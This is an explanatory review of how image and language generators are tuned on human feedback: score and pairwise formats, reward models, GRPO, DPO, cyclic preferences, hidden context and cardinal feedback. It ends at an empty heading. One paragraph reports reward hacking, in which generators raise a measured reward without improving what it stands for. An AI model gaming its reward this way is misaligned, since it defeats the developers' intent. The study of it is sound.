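# Human feedback richer than scores and pairwise choices for training generative models

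## How generative models are trained on human judgements

Generative models are programs that produce new images, text, video or other media after training on large collections of examples. This training teaches a model to imitate its examples, but people often want something else from it, so developers usually add a second stage in which they tune the model on human judgements of its outputs. The judgement is usually either a single score for an output or a choice between two outputs for the same prompt (the text in which a user describes what the model should make). The form in which a judgement is recorded is the *feedback format*, and the person who gives it, whether a paid worker, an ordinary user or a trained professional, is the *annotator*. To train on richer formats, such as marked regions or written critiques, researchers mostly use methods first built for scores and choices.

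### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most image generators in this field are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older generators, which turn noise into a picture in one step, with diffusion models, which settle the coarse structure before refining the detail.

Training works by spoiling pictures and having a neural network undo the damage. The developers take an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$. A step number $t$ sets the proportion, from a trace of noise at the lowest step to almost nothing else at the highest. The network receives the spoiled picture $x_t$ and guesses the noise in it, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the guess improves. In the notation of Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in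 *Beyond Binary Preference*, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right],$$

the squared difference between the true noise and the guess $\epsilon_\theta$, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise.

To make a new picture, the program works in reverse. It starts with pure noise and repeats the same step a few dozen times: the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise, and the program removes part of it. Most systems strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the program moves from the estimate without the prompt towards the one with it, and then past it. A number called the guidance scale sets how far.

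The training loss doesn't measure whether people like the picture. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes faults in generated images to training data that are noisy and differ from what users type. These faults are wrong numbers of objects or wrong relations between them, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people find unattractive, and harmful content. Its annotators found body problems in about 21% of the images they inspected from Stable Diffusion, an early open generator. Generators have improved a good deal since, but *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) still lists faithfulness to the prompt, correct composition, legible text and aesthetics as points on which a model often falls short after its first training.

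### Scores and choices as annotators meet them

Three datasets from 2023 set the pattern for collecting human judgements of images, and researchers still use them. One is *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues gathered through a free web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. The team also tried showing two or four images without allowing ties, but two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users more engaged. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. A later version holds 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Because the dataset keeps anonymous user identifiers, researchers also use it to study individual taste. *Personalize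 at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired contractors instead. Their dataset is known by the name of the scoring model trained on it, HPSv2. Annotators ranked a group of images for one prompt from best to worst, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four images contains six pairs, so 107,515 training groups gave 645,090 pairwise choices; the test set brings the total to 798,090. The annotators had not written the prompts, and ChatGPT had rewritten many of them to remove contradictory style words. The annotators also worked under written rules, discussed in the example below.

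ImageReward combines scoring with ranking. Annotators scored each image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity (whether the things in the picture look as they should), and ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies or blur. They then sorted all the images for the prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images to a slot. After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs.

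Collections of plain scores are older. Wu and colleagues mention AVA, a set of human ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, a similar set for generated images. Researchers used both to train an aesthetic predictor, a program that scores how attractive a picture is.

Suppose the prompt is "a man jumping into a river" and the generator returns two images. Image A is beautiful, with good light on the water, but the man is standing still on the bank. Image B shows him in mid-jump, but one of his hands is malformed. An annotator who scores overall quality from 1 to 7 might give both images a 5, taking two points off image A for the missing jump and two off image B for the hand. An annotator who has to choose between the images might pick image A. In either case, the record would contain only the scores or the choice, and would leave out the jump and the hand, which are the reasons for the judgement.

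The choice also depends on the instructions. The guidelines of Wu and colleagues tell annotators to prefer the more attractive and better-formed image even if the other matches the prompt better, so they would choose image A. Xu and colleagues also put fidelity above the match with the prompt in most cases. They make an exception for an image that matches the text clearly better and is only slightly flawed, but not if the flaw is an error in a person's body, so their annotators would choose image A too. A Pick-a-Pic user who typed the prompt because they wanted to see a jump may well choose image B. All of these people would be answering honestly, but a contractor's preference for one image over another does not mean quite the same thing as a user's.

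### From judgements to a reward

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and a generator in training produces far more images than people could judge. Researchers therefore train a *reward model* to predict how a person would judge a new output. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a *scalar reward*, a single number for overall quality. If annotators gave scores, the model can learn to predict those scores directly. A *pairwise preference* records only which of two outputs the annotator chose, so researchers need a further assumption to derive a number from it.

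That assumption is nearly always the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every output a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model gives image A a reward of 3 and image B a reward of 2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks image A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ marks the chosen output and $l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose image A and 1.31 if the annotator chose image B, so a choice to which the model gave a low probability changes the model more. A single choice doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred one image, so the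 model has to learn the size of a difference from how consistently annotators choose across many similar pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 103 and 102 predict the same 73% probability as rewards of 3 and 2, and adding a different amount to the rewards for each prompt would not change any prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states formally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Choices therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If a reward model gives 3 to a picture of a river and 2 to a picture of a cat made from a different prompt, the comparisons it was trained on do not establish that the river picture is better.

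The scoring models developed from Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 are adaptations of CLIP, a network that turns a text and an image each into a list of numbers and measures how well the two lists match. Kirstain and colleagues trained theirs, PickScore, to predict even odds when a user had declared a tie. On unseen examples it predicted the user's judgement 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing. The human judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model predicts preferences better than people do. Wu and colleagues report a similar result, with 83.3% for their model and 78.1% for one annotator predicting another. They explain that a model trained on many people's choices can learn the average taste, which a single person's choices only approximate.

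### From the reward to the generator

The most indirect way to use a judgement is to change the training data. Developers can drop low-scoring images or give high-scoring ones more weight, and then train as before. The aesthetic predictor mentioned above helped to clean the data for Stable Diffusion in this way. Xu and colleagues argue that such methods depend heavily on already having suitable images and improve the generator only mildly, though they were promoting a rival method. Developers can also leave the generator unchanged, make many images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, though this takes more computation than making a single image. When Kirstain and colleagues selected images this way with PickScore, human raters preferred them to the same model's unselected output 71.4% of the time.

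Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, changes the generator itself. It treats each denoising step as a decision that takes the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and produces a slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image receives a reward. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The method doesn't need access to the reward model's inner workings, so any rule that returns a number can supply the reward, such as a check that the text in an image is spelled correctly.

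The most widely used version for recent image generators is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four images receive 2, 4, 4 and 6, the results are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the steps that led to the best image more likely and those that led to the worst less likely, with a cap on the size of each update. Subtracting the average also removes the unknown constant for each prompt. The comparison is also crude because, as Liang and colleagues point out, every step on the way to an image gets the same credit or blame.

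When the reward model is itself a neural network, the generator can be trained more directly, by backpropagating a differentiable reward. The program computes how the reward would change if each part of the image changed slightly, then carries that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. Xu and colleagues built one such method, ReFL, based on the observation that in a run of 40 denoising steps, the rewards of unfinished images were uniformly low up to step 15 and distinguished good images from bad ones only after about step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, has the generator predict the finished image from there, and backpropagates the reward of that prediction. Always using the last step made training unstable. Xu and colleagues also mixed in the original denoising loss to keep the generator from overfitting to the reward.

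All these methods are vulnerable to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Liang and colleagues found that generators trained on preference rewards converged on a few recurring styles and colours. When the reward was an automatic check for the requested objects, the generators produced the objects but left out the backgrounds. The KL penalty slowed this down, but runs with and without it showed similar faults when they reached similar rewards. Liu and colleagues derive a related loss of variety from the objective. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the best strategy puts all its probability on the single image with the highest reward. A small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect. PickScore's makers report that it sometimes favours a more attractive image over a more faithful one, and a generator trained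 hard on such a reward could learn to do the same.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues devised it for language models, starting from the same goal of high reward with a KL penalty. That goal has an exact solution: the best model $\pi$ takes the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies the probability of each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

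$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores anything that depends only on the prompt. Substituting the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the frozen original:

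$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The quantity $h(y)$ is positive if tuning has made the output $y$ more likely and negative if tuning has made it less likely. Each update makes the chosen output $y_w$ more likely and the rejected output $y_l$ less likely. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

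A language model can state the probability of any text it might write. A diffusion model cannot do so for an image, because the same image could arise along countless denoising paths and the calculation would have to add them all up. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the probability with skill at removing noise. The program adds the same kind of noise to the chosen and the rejected image, and compares the squared error of the model in training with that of the frozen original. Writing $\Delta$ for the new error minus the original one, Meng and colleagues give the loss as

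$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta T\omega\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\right)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega$ a weight that is usually constant. Suppose the original model has an error of 0.10 on both images, and the tuned one has 0.08 on image A, which the annotator chose, and 0.11 on image B. Then $\Delta^w - \Delta^l$ is −0.03 and the loss has gone down. The model has become better at restoring image A than at restoring image B, and so more inclined to make pictures like it.

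One weakness of this substitution is that it applies a judgement of two finished pictures at every level of noise. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the quality of half-finished images and found pairs whose order at an intermediate step was the reverse of their final order. They therefore rank the intermediate images themselves, using a reward model to estimate the quality of the finished image each would lead to.

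### Three questions about any feedback format

An annotator's judgement can be lost at several points before it affects the generator's parameters, and it helps to consider each one separately. One is the feedback format, which may be unable to express the judgement. The annotator who saw that the man in image A was not jumping could not record this with a score or a choice, and more annotators, or more careful ones, would not have changed that.

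A feedback format may allow finer distinctions than people can draw consistently. Annotators disagree even on simple choices between two images. Wu and colleagues report that two annotators agree on 78.1% of pairs in the HPSv2 test set and on 65.3% in ImageReward's. Agreement also depends on which images are being compared. It was 93.1% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% between two versions of Stable Diffusion.

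Some training methods discard part of the feedback that annotators give. Diffusion-DPO's loss requires a winner and a loser, so it cannot use the ties that Pick-a-Pic users declared. ImageReward's annotators gave every image three scores and ticked a box if they saw a malformed body, but the reward model was trained only on their rankings. A malformed hand that an annotator marked could therefore affect the reward only through the image's place in the ranking.

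## What a single score or a choice between two can lose

The argument for richer feedback formats is that people judge an output by several criteria, which a single score or a choice between two outputs merges into one signal. Because no one can recover the separate judgments from that signal, a generator trained on it improves less than it otherwise would. Meng and colleagues make this argument about image generators, and hold that the structure of the signal itself limits how finely a model can improve.

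People clearly judge by several criteria, and a single score merges them. For example, the painting experts who worked with Meng and colleagues might praise a picture for its radial composition but fault it for an unclear centre, and a single score would preserve neither remark. It is less clear that the merging can't be undone, or that it harms training.

### Recovering the weights from choices

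Take the two pictures of a man jumping into a river again, and suppose an annotator marks each from 1 to 5 for match with the prompt and for plausibility (whether the things in the picture look as they should). Image A, in which the man stands on the bank, gets (2, 5). Image B, in which he jumps but has a malformed hand, gets (5, 3). If overall quality is a weighted sum of the two marks, with weights $w_m$ and $w_p$, an annotator who picks image B reveals that

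$$5w_m + 3w_p > 2w_m + 5w_p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_m > \tfrac{2}{3}\,w_p.$$

The choice shows only that the weight on match exceeds two thirds of the weight on plausibility. The weights could be equal, or match could count ten times as much. The annotator may not be using a weighted sum, since someone who judges each picture by its worst mark would also pick image B (worst mark 3) over image A (worst mark 2). A single score is no more informative. With equal weights, image B totals 8, but so would pictures marked (4, 4) or (3, 5).

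More comparisons narrow the range. Suppose the same annotator sees image C, marked (4, 2), and image D, marked (3, 4), and picks D. Then $w_m$ is less than twice $w_p$, so the ratio $w_m/w_p$ lies between 2/3 and 2. The annotator's choice between images marked (4, 3) and (3, 4) would show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Real annotators are inconsistent, which helps recover the weights because the Bradley–Terry model turns the frequency of a choice into a measure of how strong the preference is. The log-odds of picking B over A are $3w_m - 2w_p$, and those of picking D over C are $-w_m + 2w_p$. If annotators make each of these choices 73% of the time, both expressions equal 1, and the only solution is $w_m = w_p = 1$. This is logistic regression on the differences between marks. With enough varied pairs, it recovers the weights for any fixed number of criteria, so choices do not necessarily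 lose the criteria for good.

But the weights can be recovered only under three conditions. First, someone has to supply the marks for each image, because comparisons reveal only the weights. If nobody has measured match and plausibility, the choices determine only the total, which can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. Second, the pairs have to involve a trade-off. When one picture is better in both respects, a consistent annotator picks it whatever the weights are, and many pairs will be like this if one generator is simply better than another. Third, the weights have to stay the same across images. They don't if a malformed hand rules a picture out regardless of its other merits, or if match matters more for a diagram than for a dreamlike landscape. Meng and colleagues report something similar from their experts, whose list of relevant criteria changed with the content and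 style of the painting.

### What one number can represent

Single-number rewards can exactly reproduce any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of outputs, however complex the judgement behind it. The stronger argument sometimes made, that a single number cannot represent a complex judgement at all, is therefore false for such rankings. A ranking of images is complete if the judge can compare any two of them, allowing ties. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Give each image a reward equal to the number of images in the set that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as everything B equals or beats, so its reward is at least as high. If A is strictly better, its reward is higher, because A's count includes A itself and B's does not.

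However complicated a judge's rule for ranking twenty images is, whole numbers from 1 to 20 can represent the ranking, but not the reasons for it. For example, the judge might reject malformed bodies first, then compare how well the remaining images match the prompt, and consider the lighting only to break ties.

An annotator's reasons matter when data are scarce. A reward model could learn from unlimited choices that malformed hands lower the reward, but with only a few it has to work out from the pixels whether image B lost because of the hand, the light or the camera angle. Diffusion-DPO has a similar difficulty. When an annotator chooses image A, the update also favours that image's flaw, a man who should be jumping and isn't, and only other pairs can correct this. A choice between two images carries at most one bit of information, while three separate marks from 1 to 7 can carry up to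 8.4 bits, though inconsistency and overlap between the marks reduce this. If the judge is consistent, then, the problem with scalar rewards is that training needs more judgements.

Alternatively, judges may not be consistent in the required way. Their preferences may be incomplete, for example. An annotator may be unable to rank a lovely picture of the wrong scene against a clumsy picture of the right one. In a tie, a slight improvement to either picture would settle the choice, but here it might not. A forced choice then records a ranking that the annotator doesn't have, which looks like noise in the data. Separate marks for accuracy and beauty, such as (2, 5) and (5, 3), describe both pictures without ranking them, so they preserve information that a single score or a forced choice would distort.

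### Preferences that run in a circle

Judges may also have cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these, since A's reward would have to be higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, setting ties aside, a reward model can represent any pattern of preferences that contains no cycle.

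A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Suppose three annotators rank three outputs as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also shows that with three or more annotators, whose strict rankings follow a standard random model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of outputs grows. However, the cycle may involve only poor outputs that no developer would want a model to produce.

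Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a general preference model that can express cycles. It gives each output a list of numbers in place of a single reward. In the simplest version the list has two entries, and the log-odds that output $a$ beats output $b$ are

$$s(a \succ b) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign. If the second entry is 1 for every output, the score reduces to $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three outputs sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each has a score of about 0.87 over the next and beats it 70% of the time, forming a cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that lists of $2k$ numbers can reproduce any table of pairwise scores among $k$ outputs.

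Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in this model. On the circle, an output beats whatever lies within half a turn ahead of it, so no fourth output can beat all three members of the cycle. Longer lists allow such a winner, but for any fixed length there is some cycle for which no winner can exist. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward to the cyclic score. They justify this with a theorem from game theory that any such preference function splits in exactly one way into a part that a reward can express and a purely cyclic part.

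A model of cyclic preferences raises the question of what a generator should aim for, since there may be no best output. Nash learning from human feedback, which Huang and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues with introducing, treats training as a game between two generators and looks for the one with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

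Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an output of $\pi$ beats an output of $\pi'$. In the circle of three, a generator that always makes the same output loses to one that always makes the output that beats it. The solution is a generator that makes each of the three a third of the time, and it wins half the time against any opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the generators from successive rounds of their procedure approaches such an equilibrium, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove the same rate for a version that uses log-odds in place of win rates. Both proofs assume that each round's optimisation succeeds completely.

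These theorems establish what the models can express and where training leads, and leave open how often people's preferences are cyclic. Zhang and colleagues constructed their test cases from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system had rated responses separately on several aspects. One example has three responses to a question about an arts centre, with these ratings:

| Response | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
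|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 5 |

X beats Y on honesty, Y beats Z on truthfulness and Z beats X on helpfulness. These preferences form a circle because a different aspect decides each comparison. A judge who added up the three ratings every time would avoid the circle, scoring X and Z at 12 and Y at 10.

On constructed preference cycles, the general preference model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. The difference is much smaller on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry, general preference and hybrid models on the same preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter language model as the base, Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the best general preference model 70.08% and the hybrid 70.95%. Zhang and colleagues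 had reported a larger gain over Bradley–Terry on the older RewardBench, from 74.85% to 82.29% with a 2-billion-parameter base, but only from 90.56% to 91.90% with an 8-billion-parameter base.

Cyclic preferences are a poor argument against pairwise choices, because three choices can record a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Both of these models learn only from pairwise choices. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle, and neither can any format that gives each output a single score.

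### Judgements that depend on hidden context

The ratings in the table point to a more common problem. The data usually don't record what the judge was paying attention to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the criterion behind a choice, the annotator's identity, passing lapses of judgement and facts that only the annotator can see.

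Their main theorem shows that when a reward model is trained by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data, its rewards rank outputs by *Borda count*. An output's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating another output. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of rewards.

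In the river example, suppose annotators judge by match alone 60% of the time and by plausibility alone 40% of the time, and add image E, marked (1, 4), to images A and B. Image B beats image A in 60% of comparisons and has the higher average mark, 4.2 against 3.2. But image A beats image E every time, since it is better on both aspects, while image B beats image E only when annotators judge by match. The Borda counts are therefore 0.7 for image A, 0.6 for image B and 0.2 for image E, so the reward model ranks image A first. Without image E, it would rank image B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's ranking can contradict the average marks in this way even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair.

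They also prove that if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every output in the same way, the learned rewards still rank outputs by their average value. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some outputs more than others. In general, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. A choice doesn't show how much was at stake for the person making it, and cardinal feedback is meant to supply that information. A model fitted to direct scores by least squares does converge to the average across contexts, provided the scores accurately reflect value. Scores and pairwise choices therefore lose different information, and arguments that criticize them as if they were the same can mislead.

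Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried to detect hidden context from choices alone. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible rewards for each output. In one version every output has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss when an annotator picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

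where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An output that unexpectedly loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones ends up with a large $\sigma$. From these ranges the researchers compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the outputs themselves account for. A low value suggests that something unrecorded is influencing the choices.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Without labels for the criterion used, $r^2$ was 0.53 for the combined data, against 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half. The combined choices can therefore be used to detect that they disagree and on which outputs, but not to identify the criteria that were merged.

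The same experiment gives some of the better evidence that merging criteria does harm. The researchers took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
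| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average reward | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious variant ranks answers by the bottom of their predicted range, so an answer that is very helpful on one reading and very harmful on another ranks low. It roughly halved the standard model's error on the combined data but lowered helpfulness by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers who know which objective each annotator was using could train two models and combine them deliberately. Recording the objective would add only one word to each comparison. The experiment measured reward models and did not train a chatbot on them, so the size of the effect on a finished system is unknown.

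### Low scores for detailed images

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models built on CLIP, and on a similar network called BLIP, give unduly low scores to detailed, attractive images. This fault looks like the harm the argument predicts, and a generator trained on such rewards would learn to make sparse images.

Their explanation starts from what CLIP measures. They divide the information in an image $v$ into a part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and everything else, $I(v\mid t)$, such as texture and atmosphere. The CLIP score then behaves roughly like

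$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image expresses all of them. If the image contains nothing else, the score is $4/\sqrt{4\times 4}=1$. If it also contains 5 units of extra detail, the score drops to $4/\sqrt{4\times 9}$, or about 0.67, though the image matches the prompt equally well. The formula is a rough approximation, but it explains why a network trained to match images with short texts might penalise detail.

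*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* tested this by having a language model rewrite simple prompts into elaborate ones and generating images from both. Its appendix gives average scores for six generators. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the elaborate prompts lowered the CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326 and the ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. The PickScore and HPSv2 scores barely changed, going from 22.034 to 22.012 and from 0.277 to 0.276. An aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt gave higher scores to the images made from elaborate prompts.

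Ba and colleagues also compared detailed new images with the chosen and rejected images from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore ranked the detailed image above the chosen one in 75% of cases and above the rejected one in 87%. Untuned CLIP did so in 53% and 64% of cases. The bias against detailed images is therefore weaker in PickScore, which learned from people's choices, than in CLIP without that training. This is hard to explain if the choices caused the bias.

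To remedy this, Ba and colleagues kept CLIP but changed what it learned. One model learns a match score with a ceiling, so that extra detail cannot lower the score of an image that already expresses the prompt. Another takes only the image as input and learns from rankings of three images per prompt. Multiplying the two outputs gives the final reward. No annotator gave a separate score, wrote a comment or marked a region. If they describe the fault correctly, it comes from CLIP's original objective, and better-chosen ordinal data can repair it.

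It is unclear how large the fault was. Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed image was the best in each set of three because a newer generator had made it from a richer prompt. Experts checked whether 1,000 samples met the requirements, but not whether people preferred the detailed images. The new models ranked the detailed image first in 100% of test cases, so they may partly have learned to recognise the newer generator. On pairs that Pick-a-Pic users had judged, the combined model agreed with the users 66.4% of the time, against 74.8% for PickScore. However, when ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, they preferred the generator tuned on the combined reward to one tuned on PickScore 71.4% of the time.

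Other failings of these reward models, such as PickScore's weak correlation with plausibility ratings, need the same check before they are blamed on the feedback format. A fair test would keep the architecture, the images and the annotators' time fixed, and change only what the annotators record.

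## Recording how much better one output is

With a small change, annotators can also record how much better the chosen output is. *Ordinal* feedback gives only the order of outputs, while *cardinal* feedback also gives the size of the differences between them. Several formats record more than a single choice, but most capture the size of these differences only roughly or not at all.

The difference between two ratings on a scale, such as ImageReward's scale from 1 to 7, may not accurately measure how much better one output is, because the steps may not be equal. Moving from 1 to 2 may mean more to the annotator than moving from 6 to 7. In a graded comparison, the annotator sees two outputs together and marks one as slightly better or much better. These labels put the differences in order but don't show how many slight improvements equal one large one. A ranking gives only the order of the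 outputs, no matter how many it includes, so the second-place image may be almost as good as the first or almost as bad as the third.

Willingness to pay, a measure from economics, is the most an annotator would pay to receive the better output instead of the worse one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses it because money has a common unit, unlike a rating scale, where an output rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

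An annotator who prefers image B to image A in the river example might rate B 5 and A 4, call B slightly better, rank B second and A third in a set of six, or offer 40 cents to swap A for B. Only the 40-cent offer can be compared directly with what the same annotator would pay for an improvement on another prompt.

### The impossibility theorem

Tuning often improves a model on some prompts and makes it worse on others. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves the style of two other answers, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but its total gain is only 0.4, compared with 100 for model A.

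Whitfill and Slocum turn this into a theorem. A language model, in their setting, assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. The developer has complete and transitive preferences over whole models, which also satisfy two standard axioms of decision theory, continuity and independence. It follows that the developer ranks models by a sum of rewards:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

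The theorem applies to algorithms that receive choices between two responses to the same prompt and have to pick one model from a feasible set, such as all models close enough to the original. Under the theorem, no such algorithm can pick the developer's favourite model for every feasible set and every possible preference, however many choices it receives.

The proof needs only two prompts and two feasible models. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they make identical choices between responses. But one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. The algorithm receives the same dataset from both and returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

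The algorithm lacks information about how much responses differ, measured on the same scale for all prompts. A common scale matters because multiplying the rewards for one prompt by ten can change the ranking of models. The Bradley–Terry model leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, but adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the ranking.

The theorem covers only datasets of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, a narrower scope than the word "ordinal" suggests. An annotator could also choose between improvements on different prompts, such as the medical correction and the better style. Such choices would also be ordinal, and one would be enough to settle the two-prompt case. Economists use similar reasoning to derive cardinal utility from choices between lotteries, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as a format for future work.

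The theorem also doesn't show how often the problem arises. Choices are enough whenever one feasible model is at least as good as the others on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these may be mislabeled, and a better model would also have a higher loss on those.

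### Strength inferred from frequency

One could reply that the Bradley–Terry model already infers strength of preference from how often annotators choose each response, so enough choices would reveal that the medical correction matters more. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that annotators always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference, so the frequency of their choices doesn't reflect its strength.

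Whitfill and Slocum answer that how often people prefer one output to another is a poor guide to how much better it is. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because both frequencies are close to 100%, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. This objection seems right, and the formula makes the problem worse for large differences. For a reward difference of 10, the model predicts that people will choose the lower-reward output about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic dataset could distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 100.

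Their other two arguments are weaker. They point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which is too few to measure how often one is preferred. This matters less for a reward model, which pools similar pairs. They also found that the amounts their annotators offered cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic curve would, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model's assumption is about repeated judgements of one pair, and the distribution of amounts across a dataset also depends on which pairs it contains.

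### The CardinalPrefs experiment

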